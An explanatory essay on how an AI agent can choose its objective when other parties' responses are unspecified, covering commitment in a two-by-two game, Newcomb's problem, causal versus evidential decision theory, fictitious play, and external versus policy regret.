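# Choosing an AI agent's objective when the task does not say how others will respond

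## What is missing when a task leaves out other parties' responses?

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective, usually one that a person or organisation, its principal, has given it. The theory behind such agents comes largely from decision theory, which studies how a single chooser should act under uncertainty, and game theory, which studies several choosers whose actions affect one another's results. Many tasks don't fit neatly into either field, because the outcome depends on what other people, firms or programs do, and nobody has told the agent how they will behave.

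Suppose an agent sets prices for a shop. Its principal can tell it the profit for every combination of the shop's price and a competitor's price, but often can't say whether the competitor will match a price cut, ignore it, or anticipate it and cut first. The profit figures are the same in all three cases, but cutting the price is a good idea in only some of them.

### Decision problems and games

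Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella faces a decision problem. The probability of rain, say 30%, is the same whether or not she carries one. An action is one thing she can do, and a utility is a number for how good an outcome is to her. The standard advice is to choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

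In a game, at least one other player, such as a rival shop, has its own utilities and makes its own choices. The textbook chapter *Multiagent Framework* distinguishes such players from "nature", a special agent like the weather that has no preferences and acts without strategy, perhaps at random. Mathematically, adding other players is a small step. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, use stochastic games, in which the players' moves and chance together determine the next game. A Markov decision process, the usual model of a single learning agent in AI, is a stochastic game with one player.

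The agent takes an action *a*, the others respond with *r*, and the agent gets utility *u(a, r)*. "Response" is meant loosely, since *r* may include things the others did earlier because they expected the agent to act in a certain way. To choose well, the agent needs to know both *u* and the response rule, which is how *r* depends on what the agent does, but the task description gives only *u*.

If the other parties will do some fixed thing *r₀* whatever the agent does, the agent should pick the action *a* that maximizes *u(a, r₀)*. If they react to its action by a rule *R*, it should maximize *u(a, R(a))*, which can require a different action. They may also react to its policy, meaning its complete plan for what to do in every situation it may meet, which can include choosing at random. Whether an objective should then score whole policies is a separate dispute. The agent cannot learn from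 *u* which of these cases it faces.

### One game, three values

Shoham and his co-authors illustrate this with a two-by-two game. The agent picks a row and the other party picks a column. Each cell lists the agent's payoff first and the other party's second.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down gives the agent 2 against Left and 4 against Right, while Up gives it 1 and 3. Down therefore dominates Up, meaning it does better whatever the other party does. An agent that knew only its own payoffs could reasonably choose Down without further analysis.

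This fails because of the other party's payoffs. A party's best response is the choice that gives it the most, given what the others do. The other party's best response to Down is Left, which pays it 1 rather than 0, and its best response to Up is Right, which pays it 2 rather than 0. If the agent dependably plays Down, the other party will therefore play Left, and the agent will get 2. Down and Left is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each party's choice is a best response to the other's, and it is the only one in the game. At Up and Right, the agent would rather switch to Down. At Down and Right, the other party would rather switch to Left, and at Up and Left, both would rather switch.

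Suppose the agent can commit, meaning that it fixes its policy first and the other party can see that policy and respond to it. Economists also call this Stackelberg leadership. If the agent commits to Up, the other party's best response is Right, and the agent gets 3. The agent does better by playing the dominated action because dominance compares the two rows with the column held fixed, and here the other party chooses the column in response to the row.

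The commitment has to be binding, because otherwise the agent could switch to Down and collect 4 once the other party has settled on Right. If the other party expects that switch, it plays Left from the start and the agent loses its advantage. Shoham and colleagues get a similar effect without a binding promise by repeating the game. If the agent plays Up round after round, an attentive opponent may start answering with Right. They conclude that an agent learning among other learners is also teaching them. They say only that the opponent may respond this way. If it keeps playing Left, the agent earns 1 a round from Up when it could have earned 2 from Down.

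A commitment can also be random, and then it pays still more. Let the agent commit to Up with probability *p* and Down with probability 1 − *p*, and let the other party see *p* but not the draw. The other party then expects

- from Left: 0·*p* + 1·(1 − *p*) = 1 − *p*
- from Right: 2·*p* + 0·(1 − *p*) = 2*p*

The other party does better playing Right when 2*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/3. If it plays Right, the agent expects 3*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − *p*, which grows as *p* shrinks. The agent should therefore set *p* just above 1/3, which gives it a payoff just under 4 − 1/3 = 11/3, or about 3.67. At exactly 1/3 the other party is indifferent between the columns, so the agent can count on the full 11/3 only if the other party plays Right when indifferent.

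Setting *p* so close to the threshold is risky. With *p* = 0.34 the agent expects 3.66. With *p* = 0.33 the other party prefers Left, and the agent's payoff falls to 2 − *p*, or 1.67, which is less than the 2 it would get by simply playing Down. The random commitment also leaves the other party worse off, with about 0.67 instead of the 1 it had at equilibrium. Under a plain commitment to Up, the other party gets 2 and both sides do better than at equilibrium.

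All of these results come from the same *u*. Some other response rules fit it equally well:

| How the other party responds | Agent's best choice | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always plays Left | Down | 2 |
| Always plays Right | Down | 4 |
| Best response to a visible commitment to one action | Up | 3 |
| Best response to a visible commitment to a random policy | Up with probability just over 1/3 | Almost 11/3 |

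In this game the agent can work out a response rule because it knows the other party's payoffs, but it has to assume that the other party knows its own interests, acts on them, and sees what the agent has committed to. Most task descriptions leave out the other party's payoffs, the second number in each cell. Without them, the agent has no reason in the table to prefer one line to another.

A common way to fill the gap is to assume that everybody will play a Nash equilibrium. An agent that does this supplies its own rule for how others respond, and that rule could be wrong. The only equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors is for both players to choose each throw with probability 1/3, but Shoham and colleagues point out that the people who win rock-paper-scissors tournaments are never equilibrium players. The winner of a 2005 championship in Toronto, which drew 495 entrants, credited his success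 to reading his opponents' minds. Tournaments do favour players who can predict their opponents, because a player who randomises evenly can't be exploited but only breaks even on average, and so is unlikely to finish first out of 495. Shoham and colleagues also allow that equilibria are a better guide when the game is simple and the players repeat it for a long time.

### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case of this difficulty is Newcomb's problem, a philosophical thought experiment in which the other party has no stated payoffs. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, printed Nozick's own restatement of it.

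A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices, including in this situation, has set out two boxes. One holds $1,000 and is transparent in most versions. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). If the being predicted that the agent would take only the opaque box, it put $1,000,000 inside. If it predicted that the agent would take both or let a random event decide, it left the opaque box empty. The agent knows all this and chooses after the being has filled the box or left it empty.

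| | Being predicted one box (opaque box full) | Being predicted two boxes (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two arguments support opposite choices. According to the dominance argument, the money is either in the opaque box or it isn't, and nothing the agent does now will change that. Two-boxing therefore yields $1,000 more than one-boxing either way, with $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the money is there and $1,000 instead of nothing if it isn't.

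The expected-value argument relies on the being's record of correct predictions. Given that record, the being has probably foreseen the agent's choice. The agent will almost certainly leave with $1,000 if it takes both boxes and $1 million if it takes only one, so it should take one.

How good does the predictor have to be for this second argument to work? Let *q* be the probability that it predicts correctly, the same for either choice. Then

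- one box: *q* × 1,000,000
- two boxes: *q* × 1,000 + (1 − *q*) × 1,001,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*q*

One-boxing has the higher expected value when 2,000,000*q* > 1,001,000, that is, when *q* > 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than chance. At 99% accuracy, the expected value is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking two.

The figure of 0.5005 appears in the letters that readers sent to the magazine, and Nozick notes that it depends on treating each extra dollar as equally valuable. Someone who values the first thousand far more than the rest would have a different cutoff. The figure also assumes that the predictor is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. If it is right about one-boxers with probability *q₁* and about two-boxers with probability *q₂*, the condition becomes *q₁* + *q₂* > 1.001. A predictor that says "one box" for everybody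 has *q₁* = 1 and *q₂* = 0, so it doesn't meet this condition, even if it has a high overall success rate because nearly everyone it meets takes one box. The expected-value argument needs predictions that differ between one-boxers and two-boxers, and an overall success rate does not establish that they do.

### Two ways to count the evidence

Dominance arguments are not always sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. His reasoning ignores that studying changes his chance of passing. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the general requirement that, in an adequate decision table, the states that head the columns must be independent of the acts that label the rows.

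Many of the magazine's correspondents thought that in Newcomb's problem, whether the box is full is not independent of the agent's choice, since a full box is much more likely if the agent takes one box than if it takes two. They could relabel the columns of the payoff table "predicts correctly" and "predicts incorrectly". The being's accuracy is plausibly independent of the choice, and two-boxing no longer dominates, because it does worse when the being predicts correctly ($1,000 against $1,000,000) and better when it predicts incorrectly ($1,001,000 against nothing).

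Nozick had once proposed a similar rule, to use dominance only when the states are probabilistically independent of the actions, but he rejected it because of cases like this one. A man doesn't know which of two men is his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also produces a leaning towards scholarship. The son would somewhat prefer graduate school to professional baseball. But choosing graduate school would be evidence that he has the gene, so he plays baseball to improve his chances of a long life. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", and this seems right, because the son's choice is evidence about who his father is but doesn't change it. On this view, the evidence an action gives about the state should count for nothing unless the action also influences the state.

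The disagreement has since developed into two theories. Under one of them, causal decision theory, an agent evaluates an action by what it would cause, holding fixed whatever the agent cannot influence. Followers of this theory take both boxes because the agent can no longer influence what is in the opaque box.

Evidential decision theory scores an action by how good an outcome the agent should expect, given that it takes that action. Its followers take one box because doing so is strong evidence that the box is full.

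In the notation above the two differ by one term. Evidential decision theorists compute

*V(a)* = Σ *P(r | a)* · *u(a, r)*,

where *P(r | a)* is the probability of the response given the action and the sum runs over the possible responses. When the agent cannot influence *r*, causal decision theorists compute

*U(a)* = Σ *P(r)* · *u(a, r)*,

with the same probability of *r* for every action. Suppose the agent thinks the opaque box is full with probability *m*. Then *U* is 1,000,000*m* for one box and 1,000,000*m* + 1,000 for two, and two boxes win by $1,000 whatever *m* is. Where the action does influence the response, as studying influences the exam, causal decision theorists count the influence and the two camps usually agree. They would agree about an open commitment in the Up/Down game as well, because there the other party sees the commitment and reacts to it. They part company when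 an action is a sign of the response without being a cause of it.

Such situations might arise without supernatural beings, and Spencer's *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a 2018 essay collection with that title, mentions monetary policy, first-past-the-post elections and prisoner's dilemmas as examples. In the prisoner's dilemma, two isolated people each choose whether to cooperate. Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. The Stanford entry describes two players who are psychological twins and know it. If one cooperates, that is good evidence that the other will, though neither can affect the other. This assumption is unrealistic for people but ordinary for two copies of the same program.

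The usual complaint against two-boxers is that they end up poorer, which they mostly accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists reply that Newcomb's problem is an odd case that rewards irrationality, and that a one-boxer who wins a million would still have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. They can agree that it is wise to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the being makes its prediction, but deny that one-boxing is rational once the box is full or empty. William Bamberger, an economist who wrote to the magazine, argued that one-boxers mistakenly compare the average winnings of two groups of people instead of the two payoffs open to one person. Nozick thought this did not settle the question, because somebody still has to say which probabilities apply to that person.

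Philosophers disagree about whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers show that, of the 1,071 who answered the question, 39.0% accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.2% one box, and 30.8% some other answer (respondents could endorse more than one, so the figures sum to slightly over 100). Another 714 of the survey's 1,785 respondents skipped the question or said they didn't know the issue well enough, more than for any other question on the main list. Among the first 148 letters to *Scientific American* that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both, though the letter writers were not a random sample of readers.

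The agent's four outcomes rank in the same order in Newcomb's problem as in the Up/Down game. The best is the dominant action with the favourable response, followed by the dominated action with the favourable response, the dominant action with the unfavourable response, and the dominated action with the unfavourable response. The agent can derive the response from the other party's payoffs in the Up/Down game, but in Newcomb's problem it is told that the predictor has a good record and not how it makes its predictions, which is why some writers think the problem is incompletely specified. Robert Heppe, one of the magazine's correspondents, supplied the missing part when he wrote that the situation has the same structure as one in which the human moves first and openly. If he is right, one-boxing is a commitment, and the agent should make it. Nozick answered that anyone who draws such a parallel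 must also explain why the original case seems so much less clear than the substitute, without citing any difference that might affect what the agent should do.

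## When can the other parties be treated as a fixed part of the environment?

An agent can treat other people and programs as a fixed part of the environment when their behaviour does not depend on what the agent does. It can then use the simplest objective, which is to maximise expected utility given its estimate of how likely each response is. The resulting action is a best response to that estimate. The others' behaviour can still change over time, as the weather does, and the agent can keep revising its estimate. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) calls such a setting oblivious and gives the example of predicting the weather, in contrast to competing in the stock market, where other traders can react.

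An agent can safely treat the other parties as fixed when they can neither observe nor anticipate it. Treating them as fixed is also approximately right when there are so many of them that nobody adjusts to one more. A commuter choosing between two roads can take the usual traffic as given, but a navigation company that chooses for half the drivers in the city can't, because those drivers will fill whichever road it recommends. Newcomb's problem is a disputed case because the predictor can't react to the agent's choice but has already anticipated it.

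Even when the other parties can be treated as fixed, the agent's results depend heavily on how well it forecasts their behaviour. Istrate, Bonchiş and Bogdan (2025), in *On multiagent online problems with predictions*, study agents who each pay $1 a day to rent something or pledge money towards a *B*-dollar group licence that makes it free for everyone afterwards. An agent with perfect forecasts of its own needs and the others' pledges can spend as little as it would have with hindsight. If its forecast of the others is as bad as possible, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee a cost below *B* + 1 times the hindsight cost, even if the agent knows exactly how many days it will need the item.

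### Fictitious play

The best-known procedure for learning what the others do and responding to it is fictitious play, which dates from 1951. Shoham and colleagues present it as an instance of a four-step scheme:

1. Start with some model of the opponent's strategy.
2. Work out the best response to that model and play it.
3. Observe what the opponent does and update the model.
4. Go back to step 2.

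In fictitious play, the agent models its opponent by counting her past moves. Suppose she has thrown rock, scissors, paper, rock and paper in five rounds of rock-paper-scissors. The agent then assumes that she throws rock with probability 0.4, paper with 0.4 and scissors with 0.2. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, paper has an expected value of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, scissors 0 and rock −0.2, so the agent throws paper.

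Fictitious play counts the opponent's past throws and plays the best response to their frequencies. In rock-paper-scissors, this works against an opponent who draws every throw from the same distribution, because the observed frequencies approach the true probabilities. An opponent who knows the procedure can keep the same count, predict the agent's next throw and beat it round after round. Some later versions therefore give the best response the highest probability but leave some chance of every other move.

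When both players use fictitious play, the frequencies of their actions converge to an equilibrium in several kinds of game, including zero-sum games, two-by-two games with generic payoffs, and games that can be solved by repeatedly eliminating dominated actions. But Foster and Young's *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* gives examples in which such players never coordinate. Players who eventually forget old moves and sometimes act at random do coordinate in the long run, with probability one.

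Fictitious play converges in the Up/Down game, but this doesn't help the agent much. Down is the best response to any count of the other party's past moves, so the agent plays Down in every round, the other party learns to play Left, and the agent gets 2 a round. It could have had 3 by playing Up until the other party switched to Right. The agent will never find this out, because it models only how often the other party plays each column, not how that frequency depends on the agent's own row.

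Rational learning is a richer model that allows for such dependence. The agent starts with probabilities over the opponent's complete strategies for the repeated game, including strategies that react to what the agent does, and updates them by Bayes' rule. Its beliefs are guaranteed to become correct only under a strong assumption about those starting probabilities, and only about what it can observe given how both sides actually play. If it never plays Up, it may never learn how the opponent would respond to Up.

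Because learners also teach one another, Shoham and his co-authors warn that there is no particular reason to expect techniques that succeed for a single learner to work among several. They mention Q-learning, a standard method by which an agent estimates from experience how much each action is worth in each situation. Several researchers have applied it to games by letting each agent ignore the others. This is justified if the others keep choosing each move with the same probability, but it can fail if they adapt.

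### What should a learning agent achieve?

Whether fictitious play succeeds in the Up/Down game depends on what one wants from it. Shoham and colleagues complain that researchers often leave this unstated, and they separate five agendas:

- Computational: use learning as a way to compute properties of a game, such as an equilibrium. This was the original purpose of fictitious play.
- Descriptive: find out how people, animals or organisations actually learn among other learners.
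- Normative: determine which learning rules are in equilibrium with one another, for example whether fictitious play and Q-learning are best responses to each other in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.
- Prescriptive and cooperative: design the parts of a decentralised system that share one payoff, so that they adapt to each other well.
- Prescriptive and non-cooperative: design an agent that obtains a high reward, given the kinds of opponents it is likely to meet.

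An agent that sets prices for a shop falls under the last of these agendas, where reaching an equilibrium is not a goal in itself. Under the computational agenda, settling on Down and Left is a success because it is the game's only equilibrium, but the shop's owner would prefer the payoff of 3.

Shoham and colleagues have other reasons to doubt equilibrium as advice, besides the rock-paper-scissors champions who won without playing it. A strategy for a repeated game has to say what to do after every possible history, and after only ten rounds of a two-by-two game there are 4¹⁰, or more than a million, histories. Shoham and colleagues think it is unreasonable to expect players to survey all such strategies, both their own and their opponents', as an equilibrium calculation would require. They also cite the Trading Agent Competition, a contest between trading programs in which equilibrium analysis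 has played little part, though they know of one entrant that used it to good effect and of similar successes in poker.

The computer scientist Peter Stone replied in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question* (2007). He praised their account of where game theory and AI overlap, but argued that AI researchers use "multiagent learning" to cover more than game theory can usefully describe. He considered how to apply such learning in complex domains, and perhaps whether to, a large open question. His argument holds for many ordinary tasks. For example, a pricing agent may not know who its competitors are or what they can do, in which case it has no payoff table to start from.

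Where there is a table, Powers and Shoham (2004), in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, propose three requirements. All of them concern the agent's average payoff, which must come within any chosen margin ε of a target, with high probability, after a reasonable number of rounds:

- Against opponents from a chosen target class, the agent earns what a best response to the actual opponent would earn.
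- Against copies of itself, it earns at least its payoff in the worst Nash equilibrium for it, leaving out any equilibrium that another one improves on for somebody at no one's expense.
- Against anybody at all, it earns at least its security level, the most it can guarantee however the opponent plays. In the Up/Down game this is 2, which Down guarantees.

They give an algorithm that meets these requirements when the target class is stationary opponents, who draw every move from the same distribution. It starts by acting as a Stackelberg leader with a random policy, which in the Up/Down game means playing Up about a third of the time. If the opponent's moves then look stationary, it switches to a best response. If not, it keeps leading as long as that gives a good payoff, and otherwise responds to the opponent's recent moves. Whenever its average payoff falls too far below the security level,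 it returns to the safe strategy for a while.

Powers and Shoham tested this algorithm and its rivals against one another in a large suite of games, with 200,000 rounds per match. It scored higher than its rivals did against every opponent except itself. The player that did best against it was one that always leads and never adapts, because the algorithm gives way to such a player. In the game of Chicken, for instance, each of two drivers wants the other to swerve, and an agent known to respond sensibly to a driver who won't swerve will end up swerving.

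Choosing a target class means guessing how opponents respond. If the target class is stationary opponents, an agent may defect forever against tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. In Powers and Shoham's version of that game, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 a round and mutual defection gives each 1. An agent that always defects against tit-for-tat gets about 1 a round, which is the security level, so it meets every requirement even though it gets about 2 less per round than mutual cooperation would give it. Later work by the same group extended the target class to opponents who react to recent play.

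### External regret and policy regret

Much of the theory of learning in games uses a different standard, regret, which compares the agent's total payoff with what it could have had. Let *aₜ* be the agent's action in round *t* and *rₜ* the others' move. External regret after *T* rounds is

max over *a* of Σ *u(a, rₜ)* − Σ *u(aₜ, rₜ)*,

where both sums run over all *T* rounds. This is how much more the best single action would have earned against the moves the others actually made. If the agent acts at random, one takes expected values.

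Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that this loses much of its meaning when the others adapt. The first sum describes a peculiar situation in which the others react to the agent's real moves while the agent secretly plays something else. An agent can even get a low score by finding an action that provokes the others into making every alternative equally bad. They propose policy regret instead. In the same notation it is

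max over *a* of Σ *u(a, rₜᵃ)* − Σ *u(aₜ, rₜ)*,

where *rₜᵃ* is the move the others would have made in round *t* if the agent had played *a* from the start. When the others ignore the agent, *rₜᵃ* equals *rₜ* and the two measures agree.

External regret and policy regret differ in the Up/Down game. Suppose the other party opens with Left and from then on plays its best response to the agent's previous row. If the agent always plays Down, the other party always plays Left, and the agent earns 2 every round. Up would have earned only 1 per round against those same moves, so the agent's external regret is zero. But if the agent had always played Up, it would have earned 1 in the first round and 3 in each of the others, for a total of 3*T* − 2 over *T* rounds. Its policy regret is therefore (3*T* − 2) − 2*T* = *T* − 2, or almost 1 per round over a long game.

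| Policy | Total payoff | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Down | 2*T* | 0 | *T* − 2 |
| Always Up | 3*T* − 2 | *T* | 0 |

An agent that always plays Up has an external regret of 1 in every round, because Down yields 1 more whichever column the other player chooses. A designer who minimized external regret would therefore choose the policy with the lower payoff. Similarly, Shoham and colleagues point out that requiring no external regret in the prisoner's dilemma means always defecting, even against an opponent who would have rewarded cooperation.

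### When can an agent achieve low policy regret?

In this literature, low regret means regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average per round shrinks towards zero. Many algorithms achieve this for external regret. For policy regret, Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that no algorithm can achieve it against every possible opponent. Any learning algorithm plays some action *y* in the first round with probability *p* greater than zero. An opponent can impose the maximum loss of 1 in every later round if the agent opened with *y*, and no loss otherwise. The agent then expects to lose about *p* per round for the rest of the game, but would have lost nothing by always playing some other action. Nothing it does after the first round changes its losses, so it can't recover by learning, and its external regret is zero throughout.

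Arora, Dekel and Tewari show how to adapt an algorithm with low external regret to an opponent with limited memory, where the loss in each round depends only on the agent's current action and its last *m* actions. The agent repeats each action the algorithm chooses for a block of τ rounds, with τ larger than *m*, and gives the algorithm only the average loss over the block.

The Up/Down game shows why this helps. The other party reacts to the previous row, so *m* = 1. If the agent alternates single rounds of Up and Down, each Up meets Left, the response to the previous Down, and earns 1. Each Down meets Right and earns 4, so the agent wrongly concludes that Down is better. If it alternates blocks of ten rounds, Up earns 1 once and 3 nine times, an average of 2.8. Down earns 4 once and 2 nine times, an average of 2.2. Up has the higher average whenever the blocks are longer than four rounds.

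In general, if the original algorithm's external regret over *J* rounds is at most *R(J)*, the policy regret of the adapted one is at most

τ · *R(T/τ)* + *Tm/τ* + τ.

The middle term accounts for the rounds at the start of each block in which the opponent may still be reacting to the previous block. Longer blocks make that term smaller but give the algorithm fewer chances to learn. For an agent that chooses among a fixed set of actions and sees only the payoff of the one it took, the best block length gives policy regret that grows as *T*^(2/3). With two actions, *m* = 1 and losses between 0 and 1, the leading term is about 0.04 per round after a million rounds, using blocks of about 47 rounds. After a thousand rounds it is still about 0.43, which guarantees very little. Arora, Dekel and Tewari didn't know whether a better rate was possible, but according to Arora, Dinitz and colleagues,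 later work established that it isn't in this setting.

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues also show that low external regret and low policy regret can be incompatible. In their example, if the agent's previous two actions were the same, it earns 1/2 for repeating that action and 1 for switching. If the previous two actions differed, it earns nothing. Never switching gives the lowest policy regret, but switching would have earned 1 in every round, so external regret grows by 1/2 a round. The agent can keep external regret low only by earning almost nothing.

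They regard such opponents as unrealistic, and prove that the conflict disappears when both players are self-interested and use low-external-regret algorithms that are stable, meaning that the last *m* moves hardly affect what the algorithm does next. This result is less reassuring than it sounds because their definition of policy regret only considers how the agent would have done if it had played differently for the last *m* rounds. In the Up/Down game, a slow learner who has seen Down for a thousand rounds won't move to Right after a few rounds of Up, so the agent's policy regret is low by this definition even though it would have earned far more by playing Up from the beginning.

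Comparing the agent only with constant actions also misses strategies that do better. Suppose the other party in the Up/Down game uses fictitious play. If the agent plays Up in slightly more than one round out of three, the other party's count of the agent's past actions always favours Right, and the agent averages nearly 11/3, which no constant action can match. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure that includes such alternatives. It compares the agent with strategies that can react to the history of play and change over time, while the opponents react as well. By this measure, two players who use tit-for-tat have low regret, although their external regret grows with every round.

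Liu and colleagues prove that the stronger comparison is possible only under certain conditions. The strategies with which they compare the agent can't change too quickly. Neither those strategies nor the opponents' can have perfect recall, and limiting everyone to looking back a fixed number of rounds isn't enough, because players can store information in their own moves. For example, suppose an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round. If the agent defects once, the opponent defects in the next round, and its own defection then makes it defect in every later round. The opponent looks back only one round, but the effect of the agent's action never ends, so the opponent's memory is unbounded in the sense used in the 2012 theorem.

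Liu and colleagues therefore assume that opponents' memory fades exponentially. Given the most recent rounds, earlier ones can change the probability of each move by only a small factor, which shrinks quickly as the recent stretch gets longer. Any move an opponent might make after one history must also be possible after every other. Strict tit-for-tat violates this condition, but a version that sometimes cooperates or defects at random can satisfy it. With this assumption and an idealised subroutine for a hard optimisation problem, an agent can achieve low regret. Liu and colleagues also give more practical methods, one of which requires opponents to change their strategies slowly. In their experiments, minimising the new measures could lead players to more cooperative outcomes with higher payoffs in games such as the stag hunt, in which two hunters do best by hunting a large animal together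 but either can settle for a small one alone.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) suggests that an agent might estimate how its opponent responds to its policies, instead of the frequencies used in fictitious play. The agent sees only part of its surroundings, and the opponent's policy is a fixed function of the agent's last *m* policies. The agent keeps a set of models of the environment and the opponent's responses that fit the data so far. It picks the policy with the highest predicted return under the most favourable model, follows it for a stretch of play, and stops early if the data refute that model. Its policy regret grows as the square root of *T*, apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the problem, and no algorithm can improve on the square root. The result extends to opponents with unlimited memory that fades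 geometrically.

The better rate requires stronger assumptions. The true response rule must be among those the agent considers, and it must be smooth, meaning that a tiny change in the agent's policy changes the response only slightly. In the Up/Down game, if the other party sees the agent's random commitment and responds optimally, its response rule isn't smooth, because the response jumps from Right to Left as the probability of Up falls below 1/3. The rule could be smooth if the other party shifted gradually from one column to the other.

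These guarantees apply to agents that meet the same opponents repeatedly. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem played many rounds and always predicted that the agent would repeat its last choice. An agent that always took both boxes would have no external regret but a policy regret of about $999,000 per round. Causal decision theorists could recommend taking one box in most of those rounds, because each choice would affect what the predictor did next. The original problem has no later rounds, so this reason for taking one box does not apply.

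## Is Newcomb's problem incompletely specified?

In a single round of Newcomb's problem, the agent must use a short description of the predictor to work out how the prediction relates to its choice. In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) argue that this description is incomplete because it fits two different games. Each game has a clear best choice, and they attribute the paradox to confusing the two.

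### Fearful and Realist

Let *y* be the agent's choice and *g* the being's prediction. Their joint distribution gives a probability to each of the four combinations of choice and prediction, and there are two ways to factor it:

- *P(y, g)* = *P(g | y)* · *P(y)*
- *P(y, g)* = *P(y | g)* · *P(g)*

Both equations are true of any distribution. Wolpert and Benford ask who controls which factor. They draw each answer as a Bayes net, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the second variable's probabilities depend on the first. They attribute the two answers to characters named Fearful and Realist.

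Fearful thinks that the agent sets *P(y)* and the predictor sets *P(g | y)*. The predictor's accuracy is then a fixed fact that the agent can do nothing about. Let *p* be the probability with which the agent takes one box, and *q* the probability that the prediction is right, the same for either choice. The agent expects

*p* × 1,000,000*q* + (1 − *p*) × (1,001,000 − 1,000,000*q*).

This is a weighted average of the expected values of one-boxing and two-boxing, so the agent should put all the weight on the larger one. If *q* is above the familiar threshold of 0.5005, one-boxing has the larger expected value, and the agent should take one box with certainty (*p* = 1).

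Realist starts from the facts that the being has already made its prediction and that the agent doesn't know what it is. He concludes that the agent can pick any probabilities it likes for its two options and use them whatever the prediction was. The agent therefore sets *P(y | g)*, which is the same for both values of *g*, and the predictor sets only *P(g)*. If *m* is the probability that the being predicted one box, the agent expects

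1,000,000*m* + 1,000(1 − *p*).

The agent has no control over *m*, so it should set *p* = 0 and take both boxes, whatever *m* is.

Fearful and Realist describe different games. Fearful's predictor picks two numbers, its chances of being right about one-boxers and about two-boxers, while Realist's picks only *m*.

### Why the two readings conflict

It is tempting to want both an accurate predictor, as Fearful does, and a choice that is independent of the prediction, as Realist does. Wolpert and Benford prove that an agent can't have both unless its choice is certain. If the predictor is right with probability *q* about either choice, the four combinations have these probabilities:

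| | Agent takes one box | Agent takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Being predicted one box | *qp* | (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*) |
| Being predicted both | (1 − *q*)*p* | *q*(1 − *p*) |

Suppose the choice is uncertain, so that *p* lies strictly between 0 and 1. For the choice to be independent of the prediction, one-boxing and two-boxing must stand in the same proportion in both rows, which requires

*qp* · *q*(1 − *p*) = (1 − *q*)*p* · (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*).

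Dividing both sides by *p*(1 − *p*) leaves *q*² = (1 − *q*)², so *q* = 1/2. If the predictor is better than chance, the choice and the prediction can be independent only when *p* is 0 or 1.

Wolpert and Benford's own version of the proof compares ratios, one of which has a zero denominator when the predictor is perfect. Multiplying out, as above, avoids this. ICFO's *New publication in Synthese* announces a later article that builds on their work and claims to make a crucial correction to the formal proof. The later article agrees with Wolpert and Benford that the original problem lacks causal information.

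For example, if the agent chooses by flipping a coin whose result the predictor can't foresee, the predictor will be right half the time, however accurately it predicts other people. Wolpert and Benford remark that free will in Realist's sense would let the agent change the predictor's accuracy.

If an agent is certain to take one box, its choice is trivially independent of the prediction, because the choice never varies. But the predictor's accuracy then fixes *m*, which is *q* if the agent is certain to take one box and 1 − *q* if it is certain to take both. Realist assumed that the predictor sets *m* regardless of what the agent does, so his reading conflicts with Fearful's here too. If the predictor is perfect and the agent may only choose between these two certainties, it should take one box.

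A longer version of the paper, *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2018), checks whether some other mixture of the two games would work. In its framework, each player picks a set of joint distributions, and a game makes sense only if every combination of picks has exactly one distribution in common. Some combinations have no distribution in common if both players can use both sets of options, or if the agent has Realist's options and the predictor has Fearful's. If the agent has Fearful's options and the predictor has Realist's, the game makes sense, but it is the same as Realist's game.

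In a footnote to the shorter version, Wolpert and Benford let the agent pick which game to play and then play it. With a perfect predictor, Fearful's game is worth $1,000,000 and Realist's is worth 1,000,000*m* + 1,000, so the agent should pick Realist's only if *m* is above 0.999. (The footnote then advises taking both boxes in Fearful's game as well. This must be a slip, since it would pay $1,000.)

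### What Wolpert and Benford conclude

They conclude that Newcomb's question isn't properly posed because it doesn't specify which game the agent is playing. Once someone specifies the game, ordinary expected utility gives the answer and never conflicts with dominance. Fearful and Realist both maximise expected utility and differ only about which probabilities the agent can choose.

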